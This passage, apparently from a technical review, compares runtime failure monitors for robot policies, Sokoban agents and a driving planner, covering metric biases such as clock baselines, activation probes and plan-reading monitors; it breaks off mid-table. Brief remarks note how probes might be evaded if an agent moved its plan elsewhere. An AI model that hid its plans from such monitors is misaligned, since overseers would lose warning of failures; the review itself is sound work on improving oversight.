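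FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. An unfamiliar scene that the policy can handle should therefore not trigger it, and neither should brief indecision in a familiar one. Conformal prediction sets each threshold from the scores of past successful runs, so that a new successful run from the same distribution will exceed it with at most a chosen probability. This bound also holds for the combined alarm, because the alarm requires the total novelty score to exceed its threshold.

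The monitor in *ReAP* does the opposite and raises an alarm when either of its two scores is high. The first score rates the current camera images. For the second, a network uses the images and the policy's proposed actions to predict how the scene's representation will change, then rates the risk of the result. When the researchers substituted actions from other runs of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665, which shows that intended actions contain information about coming failures. This is not a test of a planner-output monitor, because the monitor itself does the simulating.

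In one test with OpenVLA, a rule that required only one of the two scores to raise an alarm caught 62 of 75 failures and raised false alarms on 21 of 75 successful runs. Requiring both scores caught 41 failures with 6 false alarms. The either-score rule therefore caught 21 more failures but raised 15 more false alarms. In a sample like this one, where half of the runs fail, that is worthwhile if the benefit of averting a failure is more than 15/21, or 0.71, times the harm of a false alarm, assuming the extra alarms come in time to help.

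### Time-weighted accuracy

Several of these studies combine accuracy and timing in a single number. The normalised detection time of an alarm is tᵢ/Tᵢ, where tᵢ is the step of the first alarm in episode i and Tᵢ is the length of the episode. Time-weighted accuracy is

½ × [ (1/N_F) Σ (1 − tᵢ/Tᵢ) + Q/N_S ],

where N_F is the number of failed episodes, the sum covers those the monitor detected, N_S is the number of successful episodes, and Q is the number of successful episodes without an alarm. If every detected failure earned full credit regardless of timing, the formula would give balanced accuracy.

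An alarm at step 20 of the warehouse robot's 30-step episode earns a credit of 1/3. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5 overall, as does one that raises an alarm at the start of every episode. A monitor that raises an alarm halfway through every failed episode, with no false alarms, scores 0.75.

The denominator varies between studies. FIPER divides the alarm step by the task's maximum episode length minus one, not by the length of the individual episode. Li and colleagues found that on one task this maximum was 120 steps, although the longest test episode lasted 100. An alarm on the last step of that episode would still get 17% of the credit.

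Time-weighted accuracy also sets an arbitrary trade-off between earlier alarms and fewer false alarms. Raising every alarm a tenth of an episode earlier improves the score as much as eliminating false alarms on a tenth of the successful episodes. The formula includes neither the consequences of a false alarm nor the response time. The warehouse robot needs an alarm by step 23 to stop in time. Alarms at steps 22 and 25 score 0.27 and 0.17, a small difference, but only the alarm at step 22 prevents the crash.

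The formula is still useful for recovering numbers that a paper does not report. If a missed failure counts as a detection time of 1, time-weighted accuracy equals

½ × [ (1 − mean detection time) + no-alarm rate on successes ].

*ReAP* reports mean detection time and time-weighted accuracy, from which the false-alarm rate can be calculated. One of the monitors it tests, Diff-DAgger, measures the uncertainty of the process that generates the robot's actions. With π₀, Diff-DAgger had a mean detection time of 0.163, the earliest of any monitor tested, and a time-weighted accuracy of 0.454. Its no-alarm rate on successful episodes was therefore 2 × 0.454 − (1 − 0.163) = 0.071. Diff-DAgger was early because it also raised an alarm on about 93% of successful episodes.

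The same calculation shows how false alarms accumulate when a monitor sets its threshold separately for each step. *ReAP* tested such thresholds with its image-based score on OpenVLA, aiming for false-alarm rates that averaged 15%, but about 70% of successful episodes had a false alarm. Calibrating the threshold on whole episodes instead reduced this to about 21%. The alarms came later, with the mean detection time rising from 0.147 to 0.450, but balanced accuracy improved from 0.618 to 0.744.

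### When does an alarm count as early?

Some studies also use annotations of when each failure began, because an alarm time expressed as a fraction of the episode's length does not show whether the alarm came before or after the failure started.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* uses such annotations to test a monitor that reads the policy's activations. The monitor learns only from whether each run succeeded. The robot may do well until near the end of a failed run, so labelling every step as a failure would be misleading. Training instead pushes the monitor's highest score in a failed run above its highest score in a successful one. It then finds the step where the failed run's score jumps most and pushes the average score after that step above the average before it.

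On tasks it had not trained on, the monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.834 with OpenVLA, compared with 0.775 for the best version of SAFE, an earlier monitor that also reads activations. Its alarms came close to the annotated start of the failure, but whether this short delay leaves enough time to intervene depends on how quickly the failure becomes irreversible. The monitor took 0.001 seconds per step, while a general vision-language model that judged the camera images took 2.343 seconds, long enough for a robot to drop what it is holding.

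*ReAP* reports a similar comparison in which a different AI model marked the failure times. The model first examined one frame in every 25 to find roughly when the failure began, then one in every three around that point. The results for π₀ below use the reported timing and false-alarm rates calculated from the formula above.

| Monitor | Failures detected, out of 60 | Average alarm time, relative to the annotated start | False-alarm rate per successful episode |
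|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | 59 | 12% of an episode before | 93% |
| ReAP | 47 | 4.5% of an episode before | 4.5% |
| FIPER | 51 | 18% of an episode after | 12% |

A monitor that alarms in almost every successful run will also alarm in most runs that later fail, often before anything has gone wrong. Diff-DAgger appears to give the longest warning, but such early alarms are little evidence that a monitor can predict failure. They should count as warnings only if alarms before the start of a failure are clearly more common than alarms by the same step in successful runs.

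Average alarm times for detected failures can also mislead because they leave out the failures a monitor missed. With OpenVLA, one version of SAFE raised alarms an average of 10% of an episode before the annotated start of the failure, but it detected only about 12 of 75 failures. FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy in that test, at 0.808, but its alarms came 49% of an episode after the annotated start, or about 260 steps late in a 535-step episode.

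*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) avoids annotation by counting an alarm as early if it comes before the shortest successful run of the same task would have ended. On ten long simulated tasks, the paper's monitor raised early alarms in 48% of failed runs and early false alarms in 7.3% of successful runs, compared with 39% and 9.0% for a version that stopped learning before deployment.

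The length of the shortest successful episode is an objective cutoff for early alarms and is easy to compute, but it has no fixed relation to when a failure occurs. Suppose the shortest success takes 100 steps. If a robot drops a cup at step 20, an alarm at step 90 counts as early even though it comes 70 steps after the drop. If a slower robot drops the cup at step 110, an alarm at step 112 does not count as early, even though it comes only two steps after the drop. Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not show whether an alarm came while recovery was still possible.

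### When the policy changes

Jadhav and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot's policy changes, using 434 recorded runs of four vision-language-action models on real robot arms. Partway through each sequence of runs, the robot switched to a different task with its own version of the policy. A fixed monitor that read the policy's activations had an average AUROC of 0.62 on the original task and 0.536 after the switch, close to chance, even though nobody had trained the new policy to evade the monitor. The monitor for π₀, however, did about as well after the switch as before.

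The proposed remedy keeps most of the monitor fixed and refits its last layer after every run, using only whether the run succeeded. After a switch to a new policy, this raised the average AUROC to 0.656. The updated and fixed monitors both scored 0.53 over the first 10 runs, but by runs 21 to 30 the updated monitor scored 0.71 and the fixed one 0.51. An operator would therefore have to rely on a weak monitor while the policy is newest.

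The monitor also adjusts its alarm threshold, but only after successful runs. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The threshold therefore holds steady on average when one successful run in ten sets off a false alarm. In simulation, the false-alarm rate stayed at 8% to 9% overall but rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together.

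The threshold must be updated only after successful runs. When the researchers also updated it after failures, correct alarms pushed it up. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures instead of 94%. The method also requires knowing how each run would have ended, which can't be observed if an alarm stops the robot.

### How a clock can beat a monitor

In many robot tests, an episode stops as soon as the robot succeeds but continues until time runs out if it fails, so failed episodes are longer. Any monitor that waits long enough before raising an alarm will therefore mostly flag failed episodes. Li and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing a clock, whose score is the number of steps so far. It receives no images, activations or actions, but it goes through the same calibration as the real monitors.

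In recordings of a real robot pushing a chair, the ten successful runs ended between steps 12 and 24, and the ten failures lasted between 40 and 84 steps. With a threshold set from other successful runs, the clock raised its alarm at step 24. It caught all ten failures and raised two false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. Five variants of monitors that measure the consistency or uncertainty of the robot's actions scored between 0.75 and 0.85. The language model GPT-4o, judging camera images, scored 0.95, but its alarms came at step 38 on average.

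It is possible to calculate how well any clock could do from the episode lengths alone. Let F_S(τ) be the share of successful episodes that last at most τ steps, and let F_F(τ) be the same share for failed episodes. Number the steps from 0, and consider a detector whose alarm depends only on the step number:

1. Its first alarm comes at some fixed step τ, so it sounds in every episode longer than τ steps and in no others.
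2. Its detection rate is therefore 1 − F_F(τ), and its no-alarm rate on successes is F_S(τ).
3. Its balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, ½[1 + F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)].
4. The best choice of τ makes the gap F_S(τ) − F_F(τ) as large as possible. If D⁺ is that largest gap, no clock can exceed ½(1 + D⁺), and the best clock reaches it.

A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, which is also within this limit. If 90% of successes but only 10% of failures end by step 30, a clock can reach ½(1 + 0.8) = 0.9. Li and colleagues calculated the ceiling for 25 published sets of robot episodes and found that it was at least 0.76 in 21. In the other four, most successful episodes also ran to the time limit.

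They then compared the calibrated clock with FIPER on the five tasks from FIPER's original tests, after reproducing FIPER's published results to within 0.05.

| Task | FIPER, balanced accuracy | Clock, balanced accuracy | FIPER, time-weighted accuracy | Clock, time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
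| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four tasks. On Stacking it never raised an alarm, because its threshold came from successful calibration runs and was too high for the test runs. A better threshold would have given a balanced accuracy of 0.99.

The largest difference was on PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. Every failure ran to the 38-step limit, while almost every success ended sooner. FIPER and the clock both caught nearly all failures, but FIPER raised false alarms on 56% of successful episodes and the clock on only 6%. FIPER's false-alarm rate and time-weighted accuracy imply that it detected failures about a third of the way through the episode on average, well before the clock, so the result does not mean that FIPER was only measuring time. But the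 clock's result shows that a monitor can reach a high balanced accuracy on such episodes without detecting anything about the robot's behaviour.

To isolate the cause, Li and colleagues ran 816 new simulated episodes with a fixed policy, GR00T N1.7, after settling their analysis plan. They scored the clock on the same episodes under two stopping rules, so the robot's behaviour was identical in both cases. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every episode continued to the time limit and 0.965 when successful episodes stopped at success. Under the second rule, it caught every failure and raised false alarms on 7% of successes. The researchers note that the set-up almost guarantees this outcome, since every failure runs to the limit. The experiment also shows that this policy's successes end early enough for the effect to be large.

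Time-weighted accuracy was much harder to exploit with the clock. To avoid false alarms, the clock has to wait until most successful runs have finished, and by then detecting a failure adds little to the score. Its time-weighted accuracy of 0.525 on PushT implies that it raised the alarm about 89% of the way through. Across the five tasks, the clock never scored significantly higher than FIPER on this measure, and it scored clearly lower on Stacking and Pretzel.

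The protection is only partial. The best possible clock, with its alarm step chosen using the test episodes, would have had higher time-weighted accuracy than FIPER on Stacking (0.646 to 0.617) and PushT (0.570 to 0.554). Episode lengths alone could therefore account for scores as high as FIPER's on those two tasks, although an operator could not choose the alarm step this way in practice.

A robot that is taking much longer than usual may well be in trouble, so elapsed time is legitimate evidence, and a simple timer is an easy way to use it. A more elaborate monitor should be judged by how much it adds to the timer.

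### Comparing episodes at the same step

To fix this, Li and colleagues choose a step, keep only the episodes of a task that are still running, and check which of them have already triggered an alarm. At step 20, an alarm based only on the clock has sounded in either all of these episodes or none, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5. Any accuracy above 0.5 must come from other information.

By this test, FIPER's balanced accuracy a quarter of the way through the time limit was 0.547 on Sorting, 0.601 on Stacking and 0.669 on Pretzel. On PushT it was 0.533, and it did not clearly exceed chance at the quarter, halfway or three-quarter points. The PushChair recordings had too few successful runs lasting that long to calculate a score.

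Some monitors detect more than elapsed time. In the 816 episodes with GR00T, a score based on how unfamiliar the camera images looked had an AUROC of 0.905 when the researchers used each episode's highest score and stopped successful episodes early. Among episodes still running at the same step, the AUROC was lower but still well above chance: 0.731 a quarter of the way through, 0.759 halfway and 0.682 at three-quarters.

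Images may add little to what simpler sensors provide. In a separate test on 1,248 episodes, the researchers compared a monitor that received the robot's position and past actions with one that also received a measure of how unfamiliar the image looked. The image measure raised AUROC by 0.0035, less than the 0.02 they had set in advance as large enough to matter. The robot had already used the images to choose its actions, so the simpler monitor may have received some visual information indirectly.

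Comparing episodes at the same step introduces its own selection effect, because quick successes drop out. In the GR00T test, all 500 failures were still running at each of the three points, but the number of successes fell from 226 to 81 and then to 42. The remaining successes were slow, and some may have been slow because the robot nearly failed, so they are probably harder to tell apart from failures. A lower score late in the episode could therefore reflect a harder comparison rather than a worsening monitor. The score is still relevant to an operator's decision at that step, because the operator faces the same harder comparison. However, scores at different steps describe different groups of episodes.

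Another option is to cut every episode of a task to the length of its shortest one, as SAFE does. This keeps every episode, but the test then covers only the beginning of the task. On four of FIPER's five tasks, that is the first 16% to 24% of the time limit. Episodes also have to be compared within each task. When Li and colleagues pooled ten tasks from SAFE's simulated episodes, the clock still had an AUROC of 0.59 after the cut, because tasks with different cut-off points also had different failure rates. For new tests in simulation, the simplest solution is to let every episode run to the same limit, whether or not the robot has succeeded.

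Many reinforcement-learning agents show the opposite pattern, in which a crash ends the episode and a successful agent carries on. The bias then lowers the monitor's score, because successful episodes leave more time for false alarms. If crashes end an episode after 10 steps and successful episodes last 20, a monitor that alarms at random on 5% of steps has a balanced accuracy of 0.38, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Comparing episodes at the same step removes this bias too, but it can exclude crashes. In this example, a comparison at step 15 would leave out every crash. If crash times varied, even a comparison at step 5 would leave out any earlier crashes, which give an operator the least time to respond.

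## Direct comparisons of planner outputs and internal activations

The robot policies in most of those recordings have no explicit planner, so the tests cannot show whether a monitor does better reading a plan or activations. Chung and colleagues compared the two in a puzzle game, using agents trained by reinforcement learning. Other researchers have since decoded plans from one type of opaque agent in that comparison and compared a planned route with activations inside a single driving system.

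Most of this evidence is about how accurately a monitor can forecast behaviour or failure. A few of the studies also cover false alarms or timing, but none tests an agent that adapts to the monitor.

### Forecasting four agents in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can push a box but not pull it, so one careless push into a corner can make the level impossible to solve. Chung and colleagues trained four kinds of agent on the game, each for 25 million steps:

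- **MuZero** searches through simulated futures with a fixed procedure, using 100 simulations per move.
- **Thinker** also simulates futures in a learned world model, but it learns how to use the model instead of following a fixed search procedure.
- **DRC**, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, has no world model. It is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, and it runs several rounds of computation before each move. It behaves as if it plans. For example, it solves more levels when it has extra time to compute.
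- **IMPALA** has no world model and shows no sign of planning.

The researchers then trained a separate network, the predictor, on two forecasting tasks. In the first, it predicted the agent's next five actions, and a forecast counted as correct only if all five were right. In the second, it predicted whether the agent would stand on a particular empty blue square within five steps. The square had no effect on the game.

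Every predictor received the current board state and the agent's current action. A baseline version received only these, while the full version also received information from inside the agent. The table shows how much that information helped.

| Agent | Extra information | Forecasting five actions | Forecasting the blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The simulated sequence that the search visited most | Accuracy rose from 40% to 87% | Clear improvement |
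| Thinker | All simulated sequences and a summary of the search | Similar gain | Clear improvement |
| DRC | Internal state after each round of computation | Moderate gain | No gain |
| IMPALA | Activations of the last convolutional layer | Moderate gain | No gain |

If errors were independent, 87% accuracy on five-action sequences would mean about 97% accuracy per action, and 40% would mean about 83%. The baseline predictor therefore probably got most individual actions right, but too few to forecast a whole sequence reliably.

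Chung and colleagues suggest that activations did not help with the blue square because the square does not affect the reward, so training did not push DRC and IMPALA to track it. Forecasts of the event improved slightly when the predictor read all of IMPALA's convolutional blocks instead of only the last, perhaps because earlier layers still encode the square. Activations may likewise lack the information a probe needs to detect a harm that the reward function leaves out.

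The researchers also trained a world model alongside the opaque agents, DRC and IMPALA, and ran each agent in it for five steps. The agents did not use this model to choose their actions. On both tasks, predictors that received these simulations did better than those that read MuZero's or Thinker's plans. The world model was so accurate that the agents behaved in it almost exactly as they would in the real game.

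Such accuracy is much harder to achieve on a public road, so the researchers made the world model worse in three ways. They shrank it, replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, and displayed the player up to one square away from its true position. Action forecasts based on plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulations. Chung and colleagues argue that this is because a planner can still choose sensible moves when it predicts future states poorly, whereas an opaque agent in a poor simulation encounters strange states and behaves differently than it would in reality.

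Neither method was consistently more robust for the blue square. The square disappeared from the smallest world model's predicted images, and a correct list of moves is less useful if the predictions omit the hazard. These tests used only one trained agent of each kind, so differences between training runs could explain some of the results.

### Why the agents are hard to compare

The rise from 40% to 87% is a fair measure of what MuZero's plan adds, because the agent and the task stayed the same. Comparing MuZero with DRC is less informative because the predictors not only read different information but also had to forecast different behaviour, and one agent may be easier to predict than the other. The researchers never gave a predictor MuZero's activations in place of its plan, so a probe of those activations might have worked just as well.

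The plan was also easier for the predictor to use, because its actions, rewards and predicted boards were already in the form that the predictor had to output. To use DRC's internal state, the predictor first had to learn what the activations meant, from at most 50,000 steps of play. A small gain from activations could therefore be due to the predictor's limits rather than to information missing from them.

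The experiment did not measure lead time. An agent that reaches the blue square on the next step counts the same as one that reaches it on the fifth, although only the second would leave an operator much time to respond. It did not measure a false-alarm rate either. For the blue square, the researchers report an F1 score, which is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed events. A monitor with 80 correct alarms, 20 false ones and 20 missed events has an F1 score of 0.8. Its false-alarm rate is 20% if there were 100 harmless cases and 2% if there were 1,000, but the F1 score is the same.

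Finally, Chung and colleagues made their planners unusually easy to read. During training, they penalised the world model for the distance between each predicted state and the true one. The penalty favoured representations of the whole board, including the blue square, and did not make the agents play worse. An operator who trains a planner could therefore do the same, but one who buys a finished planner may not be able to.

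### Would an ordinary planner be as readable?

Standard MuZero training has no such penalty for inaccurate states. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether the model at least predicts rewards well. For a sequence of h actions, they compared the true discounted reward with the model's prediction:

error = |Σ γᵏrₜ₊ₖ − Σ γᵏr̂ₜ₊ₖ|, for k from 0 to h − 1,

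where r is the true reward and r̂ the predicted one.

In a study of MuZero, researchers trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The model's prediction errors were close to zero over short sequences but grew as the sequences approached the 5 or 10 steps that MuZero simulates during training. This happened even when the model was predicting the results of the agent's usual behaviour. Errors were larger still for actions the agent rarely chose. A monitor that relies on these predictions may therefore be least accurate when the agent does something unusual, which is often when a warning matters most.

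MuZero can still play well because its search favours familiar actions, for which its learned model is more accurate. When He and colleagues removed this bias from the search, planning with the model failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout.

Guei and colleagues found that adding a decoder to make MuZero's states readable had little effect on how well it played. With a decoder, its average score was 359 in Breakout and 4,529 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 383 and 3,733 without one. But the decoded images could omit important objects. In Breakout, the ball was missing even from images of the current state, before the model had simulated anything.

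Their work also shows that good play is weak evidence of an accurate plan. MuZero averages many value estimates during its search, and in Go the errors in these estimates partly cancelled out, so the agent could choose a good move even when individual simulated states were wrong. In the board game Gomoku, its search included impossible positions, such as a stone on an occupied point, and moves after the game had ended.

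*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that the hidden states MuZero predicts during planning often differ from those it would compute from real observations. A probe trained on states from real observations could therefore be inaccurate on predicted ones. The paper also found that extra training objectives can bring the two kinds of states closer together, which makes the search easier to interpret.

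Searching for longer can make a plan less trustworthy. A planner looks for actions that its model predicts will succeed and may find a sequence that exploits an error in the model. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested two common search methods, CEM and MPPI, on publicly released world models. On up to half of the problems that CEM had already solved, further search ended in a plan that scored well under the model but was wrong.

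The paper's remedy is to check whether a plan's actions match its predicted states. A separate network estimates the total action needed to get from each predicted state to the next. If this estimate differs from the actions in the plan, the planner gives the plan a worse score. The check adds only 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time. A monitor could use the same mismatch as an alarm score, although a plan can pass the check and still be harmful.

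### Plans inside an opaque agent

The best case for probes comes from DRC, the opaque agent that seems to plan. DRC's internal state has the same layout as the board, with 32 activations for each square in each of three layers. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on these activations to predict two things about every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever will
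- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever will.

Each square's label depends on what happened during the rest of the episode. The forecasts therefore extend to the end of the episode but do not include a time. A probe might predict that the agent will push a box left from a certain square, but not whether this will happen in 2 steps or 40.

Each probe used the 32 activations at one square to choose among five answers (up, down, left, right or never), which takes only 160 parameters. These probes did far better than probes that used the board directly. Together, their answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although some routes had gaps.

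The routes also changed as the agent computed. In one example, the agent first planned a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was impossible. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first sign of a harmful plan might therefore react to plans the agent was about to abandon.

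To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' directions to the activations so that the agent would represent the long route as its plan. Doing this in the last layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. The figures for pushing a box along a longer route were 80.6% and 4.1%.

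Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that much of the plan can be read without a probe. They examined the 96 channels of another DRC network, each of which has one activation per square. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, high activation on a square indicates that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction.

Some path channels predict moves well up to about 10 steps ahead. Others predict moves beyond 10 steps, up to the end of the episode. The long-range channels are useful when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. They store the second box's move well before the first box has passed, and the short-range channels take over after it passes.

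The agent depends heavily on these path channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels. Four more separately trained networks showed the same kind of structure.

The study also found a weakness in earlier probes, which gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan as well as to path channels. Interventions using the probes for agent movement changed the agent's next move in 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% when the researchers changed the relevant path channels directly. A probe that relies on correlated channels may be easier to evade, because training could remove the correlation without changing the plan. Path channels might be harder to avoid because the agent needs them to play well, but training could also teach it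 to store its plan elsewhere. Neither study tested whether training has these effects.

These results change how to interpret Chung and colleagues' finding that DRC's activations did not help predict visits to the blue square. Bush and colleagues' probes predict almost the same thing, namely which squares the agent will step onto. Their agent had trained for ten times as long, so it may have formed clearer plans. Their probes also had an easier task because they read each square separately and learned from a label for every square, while Chung and colleagues' predictor had to compress the whole board and learn from one yes-or-no label per step. DRC's activations may therefore have contained the relevant information in a form that the predictor could not easily use.

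### A planned route and activations in the same system

A cleaner comparison gives monitors a plan, activations, or both from the same system. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) does this with VAD, which turns camera images into a planned route of six points covering the next three seconds. VAD learned from human driving and outputs a route directly, without comparing simulated futures, so it is not an explicit planner as defined here. Its route is still the kind of output a planner-output monitor would read.

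The researchers trained three monitors, all the same type of small network, and tested how well each predicted several kinds of failure. The first was a probe that read 512 activations from the part of VAD that plans the route. The second received only 24 numbers describing the planned route, the vehicle's current state and the driving command, such as "turn left". The third received both sets of inputs.

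| Failure | Activations, AUROC | Route, vehicle state and command, AUROC | All inputs, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route averages over 2 m from the human driver's | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Planned route is over 1 m too far to one side after 3 seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Planned direction is over 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Planned route passes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
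| Planned route touches the road boundary when the human driver's does not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Adding activations never produced a gain distinguishable from chance. The same was true of LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images. Activations alone gave an AUROC of 0.780, the finished map alone gave 0.825, and both together gave 0.811. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding activations to the map ran from −0.035 to +0.008, so a small benefit is still possible.

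The first three failures in the table partly favour the monitor that reads the route. VAD's average error is

(1/6) Σ ‖ŷₖ − yₖ‖,

where ŷₖ is a point on VAD's route and yₖ is the matching point on the human driver's. The route-reading monitor already has every ŷₖ, so it only has to judge where the human driver would have gone. If VAD plans to drive straight on after a command to turn left, the monitor can spot the likely error without any information about the surroundings. It is therefore partly predicting a label from one of the label's own ingredients.

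To address this, Advani and colleagues tested the monitors on the two physical failures at the bottom of the table. Labelling these failures requires the positions of other road users or the road's edge, which the route-reading monitor does not receive. That monitor still matched the probe at predicting close passes and had a higher AUROC for boundary contact, so the circular labels do not explain the whole result. But all the monitors were much worse at predicting close passes, which are closer to what an operator would want to prevent.

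The result also depends on the baseline. For a failure that combined large route errors with collisions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.844. The route and command reached 0.815, and the vehicle's state and command reached 0.753, but the route, state and command together reached 0.900. A study that used either of the two weaker baselines as its only one would have concluded that activations were better.

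A monitor can also achieve a high AUROC by separating easy cases from hard ones, without predicting which hard cases will fail. VAD makes more direction errors in turns, so the driving command alone predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.795. Among sharp turns, where the errors are most common, every monitor was close to chance. The problem with clocks in robot tests is similar.

The paper also reports results for each monitor when it flags the riskiest 20% of frames. These results imply the false-alarm rates. In 10,000 frames, about 3,137 would be failures of the combined kind. The probe would miss 1,600 failures in the 8,000 frames it did not flag, so it would catch 1,537 and raise 463 false alarms, for a detection rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7% per frame. The route-reading monitor would detect 57% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 3.3%.

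None of these figures measures lead time. The test was open-loop: VAD planned routes for recorded drives but never controlled the car, so the recording followed the human driver's route whatever VAD planned. In a real drive, VAD might correct a bad plan a moment later, or one mistake might lead to another. Other drivers might move out of the way. Tests of monitors that brake or replan have to account for these reactions, which a recording cannot show.

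### Why activations hold no extra information in principle

A mathematical argument set out by Gao limits what any probe can add. Let O be all the information that an agent has observed, Y the event that a monitor is trying to predict and A the agent's activations. If the network is deterministic, its activations are a fixed function of its observations, A = f(O). Any alarm rule h that reads the activations is then equivalent to a rule that reads the observations:

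h(A) = h(f(O)).

A monitor that could use any rule would therefore do at least as well with the observations O as with the activations A. Once the observations are known, the activations provide no further information about the event Y, so I(Y; A | O) = 0.

The same limit applies to a deterministic plan. In Chung and colleagues' standard version of Sokoban, the agent chooses actions greedily, so a perfect predictor should be able to forecast MuZero's next five moves from the board alone, unless its search involves randomness. MuZero's plan raised accuracy to 87% because it provided the results of computation that the predictor would otherwise have had to reproduce. A plan that involves random choices, such as a language model's written reasoning, can contain extra information because it records which choices the model made.

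For the argument to apply, O must include everything that went into the activations. DRC carries information between steps, so O would have to include earlier boards as well as the current one. The argument also does not explain the driving results. VAD's activations come from camera images, which the route-reading monitor never received, so the activations could have contained useful information about nearby cars or the road's edge. Advani and colleagues found that the activations added no clear benefit, but this finding covers only the probes and failures they tested.

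Activations can still be much easier to use than raw observations. Bush and colleagues' probes needed only 160 parameters because DRC had already computed a plan. Without its activations, a monitor would have to learn to solve Sokoban much as DRC did. Gao argues that showing this advantage requires a separate test, which compares monitors with equal compute or measures how their accuracy improves with more training data. A higher score for a probe does not by itself show that the activations contain anything hidden from an outside observer.

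### Planned actions and activations in robots

Tests on robots add some evidence about timing. Many robot policies plan actions in short sequences called action chunks, which a monitor can read as well as activations. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses two properties of these chunks. The first is how much a new plan differs from the previous one. If the robot plans ten actions, carries out five and then plans ten more, the two chunks overlap by five actions, and the monitor measures the average squared difference between the two versions of those five. The second is the overall size of the planned movements, since large corrections often come before a failure.

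The table compares its AUROC with that of the best monitor that reads activations. Both use only the first quarter of each episode.

| Robot policy | Familiar tasks: planned actions | Familiar tasks: activations | New tasks: planned actions | New tasks: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 0.801 | 0.796 | 0.714 | 0.628 |
| OpenVLA | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.738 | 0.679 |
| GR00T | 0.774 | 0.742 | 0.763 | 0.703 |
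| π₀.₅, short tasks | 0.700 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.731 |

Planned actions did better than internal activations on new tasks for all four policies, although the difference for π₀.₅ was tiny. On familiar tasks, planned actions did better for two policies and activations did better for the other two. Huang and colleagues suggest that activations mix information about the robot's behaviour with the appearance of the scene, so a probe learns details that do not carry over to other tasks. A survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), adds that activations can signal a failure before it is visible, but that a monitor using them has to be refitted for each policy.

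Episode length may explain part of these scores. Huang and colleagues' monitor receives the current step number as an input, and the first quarter of a longer episode reaches higher step numbers. The paper's AUROC does not compare episodes at the same step.

Another approach is to simulate the planned actions in a separate world model, much as Chung and colleagues did with DRC and IMPALA. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Foresight* on household tasks averaging more than 8,000 steps. Their monitor had an AUROC of 0.76 and a balanced accuracy of 0.78, while the best results from four earlier kinds of monitor, one of which reads activations, were 0.72 and 0.64. The balanced accuracies are probably optimistic, because they report the threshold setting that worked best in their tests.

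Some robots use world action models, which first generate images of how a task should unfold, then work out the actions needed to make it happen. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (Qin, Tan and Wang, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps these images and compares them with camera images as the robot moves. The monitor has to ignore harmless differences, such as visual flaws in the generated images, so the researchers trained it on examples in which they had disturbed the robot's actions and on complete episodes labelled as successes or failures. It separated failed from successful episodes with an AUROC of 0.992.

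This kind of monitor is well suited to detecting that a robot has dropped a mug it planned to hold, but only after the robot has begun to depart from its plan. It may also miss a plan that is harmful from the start, because the robot's movements would match the images it had generated.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues come closest to testing whether alarms arrive in time, because they compared monitors against the last point at which each robot could still recover. A monitor that reads activations ranked failures well, but a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave 26.5% in the test. A monitor that measured disagreement among several samples of π₀.₅'s planned actions had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, but acting on its alarms was still estimated to do more harm than good. In one set of tests with OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, the activation-based alarms were no better timed than random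 ones, about 73% of which came too late for the robot to recover.

### What the studies measured

The table shows how fully the main studies cover lead time, false alarms and adaptation. Several read planned actions or routes from systems that do not simulate futures, so even their partial results may not apply to explicit planners.

| Study | What it reads | Lead time | False alarms at a fixed threshold | Adaptation |
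|---|---|---|---|---|
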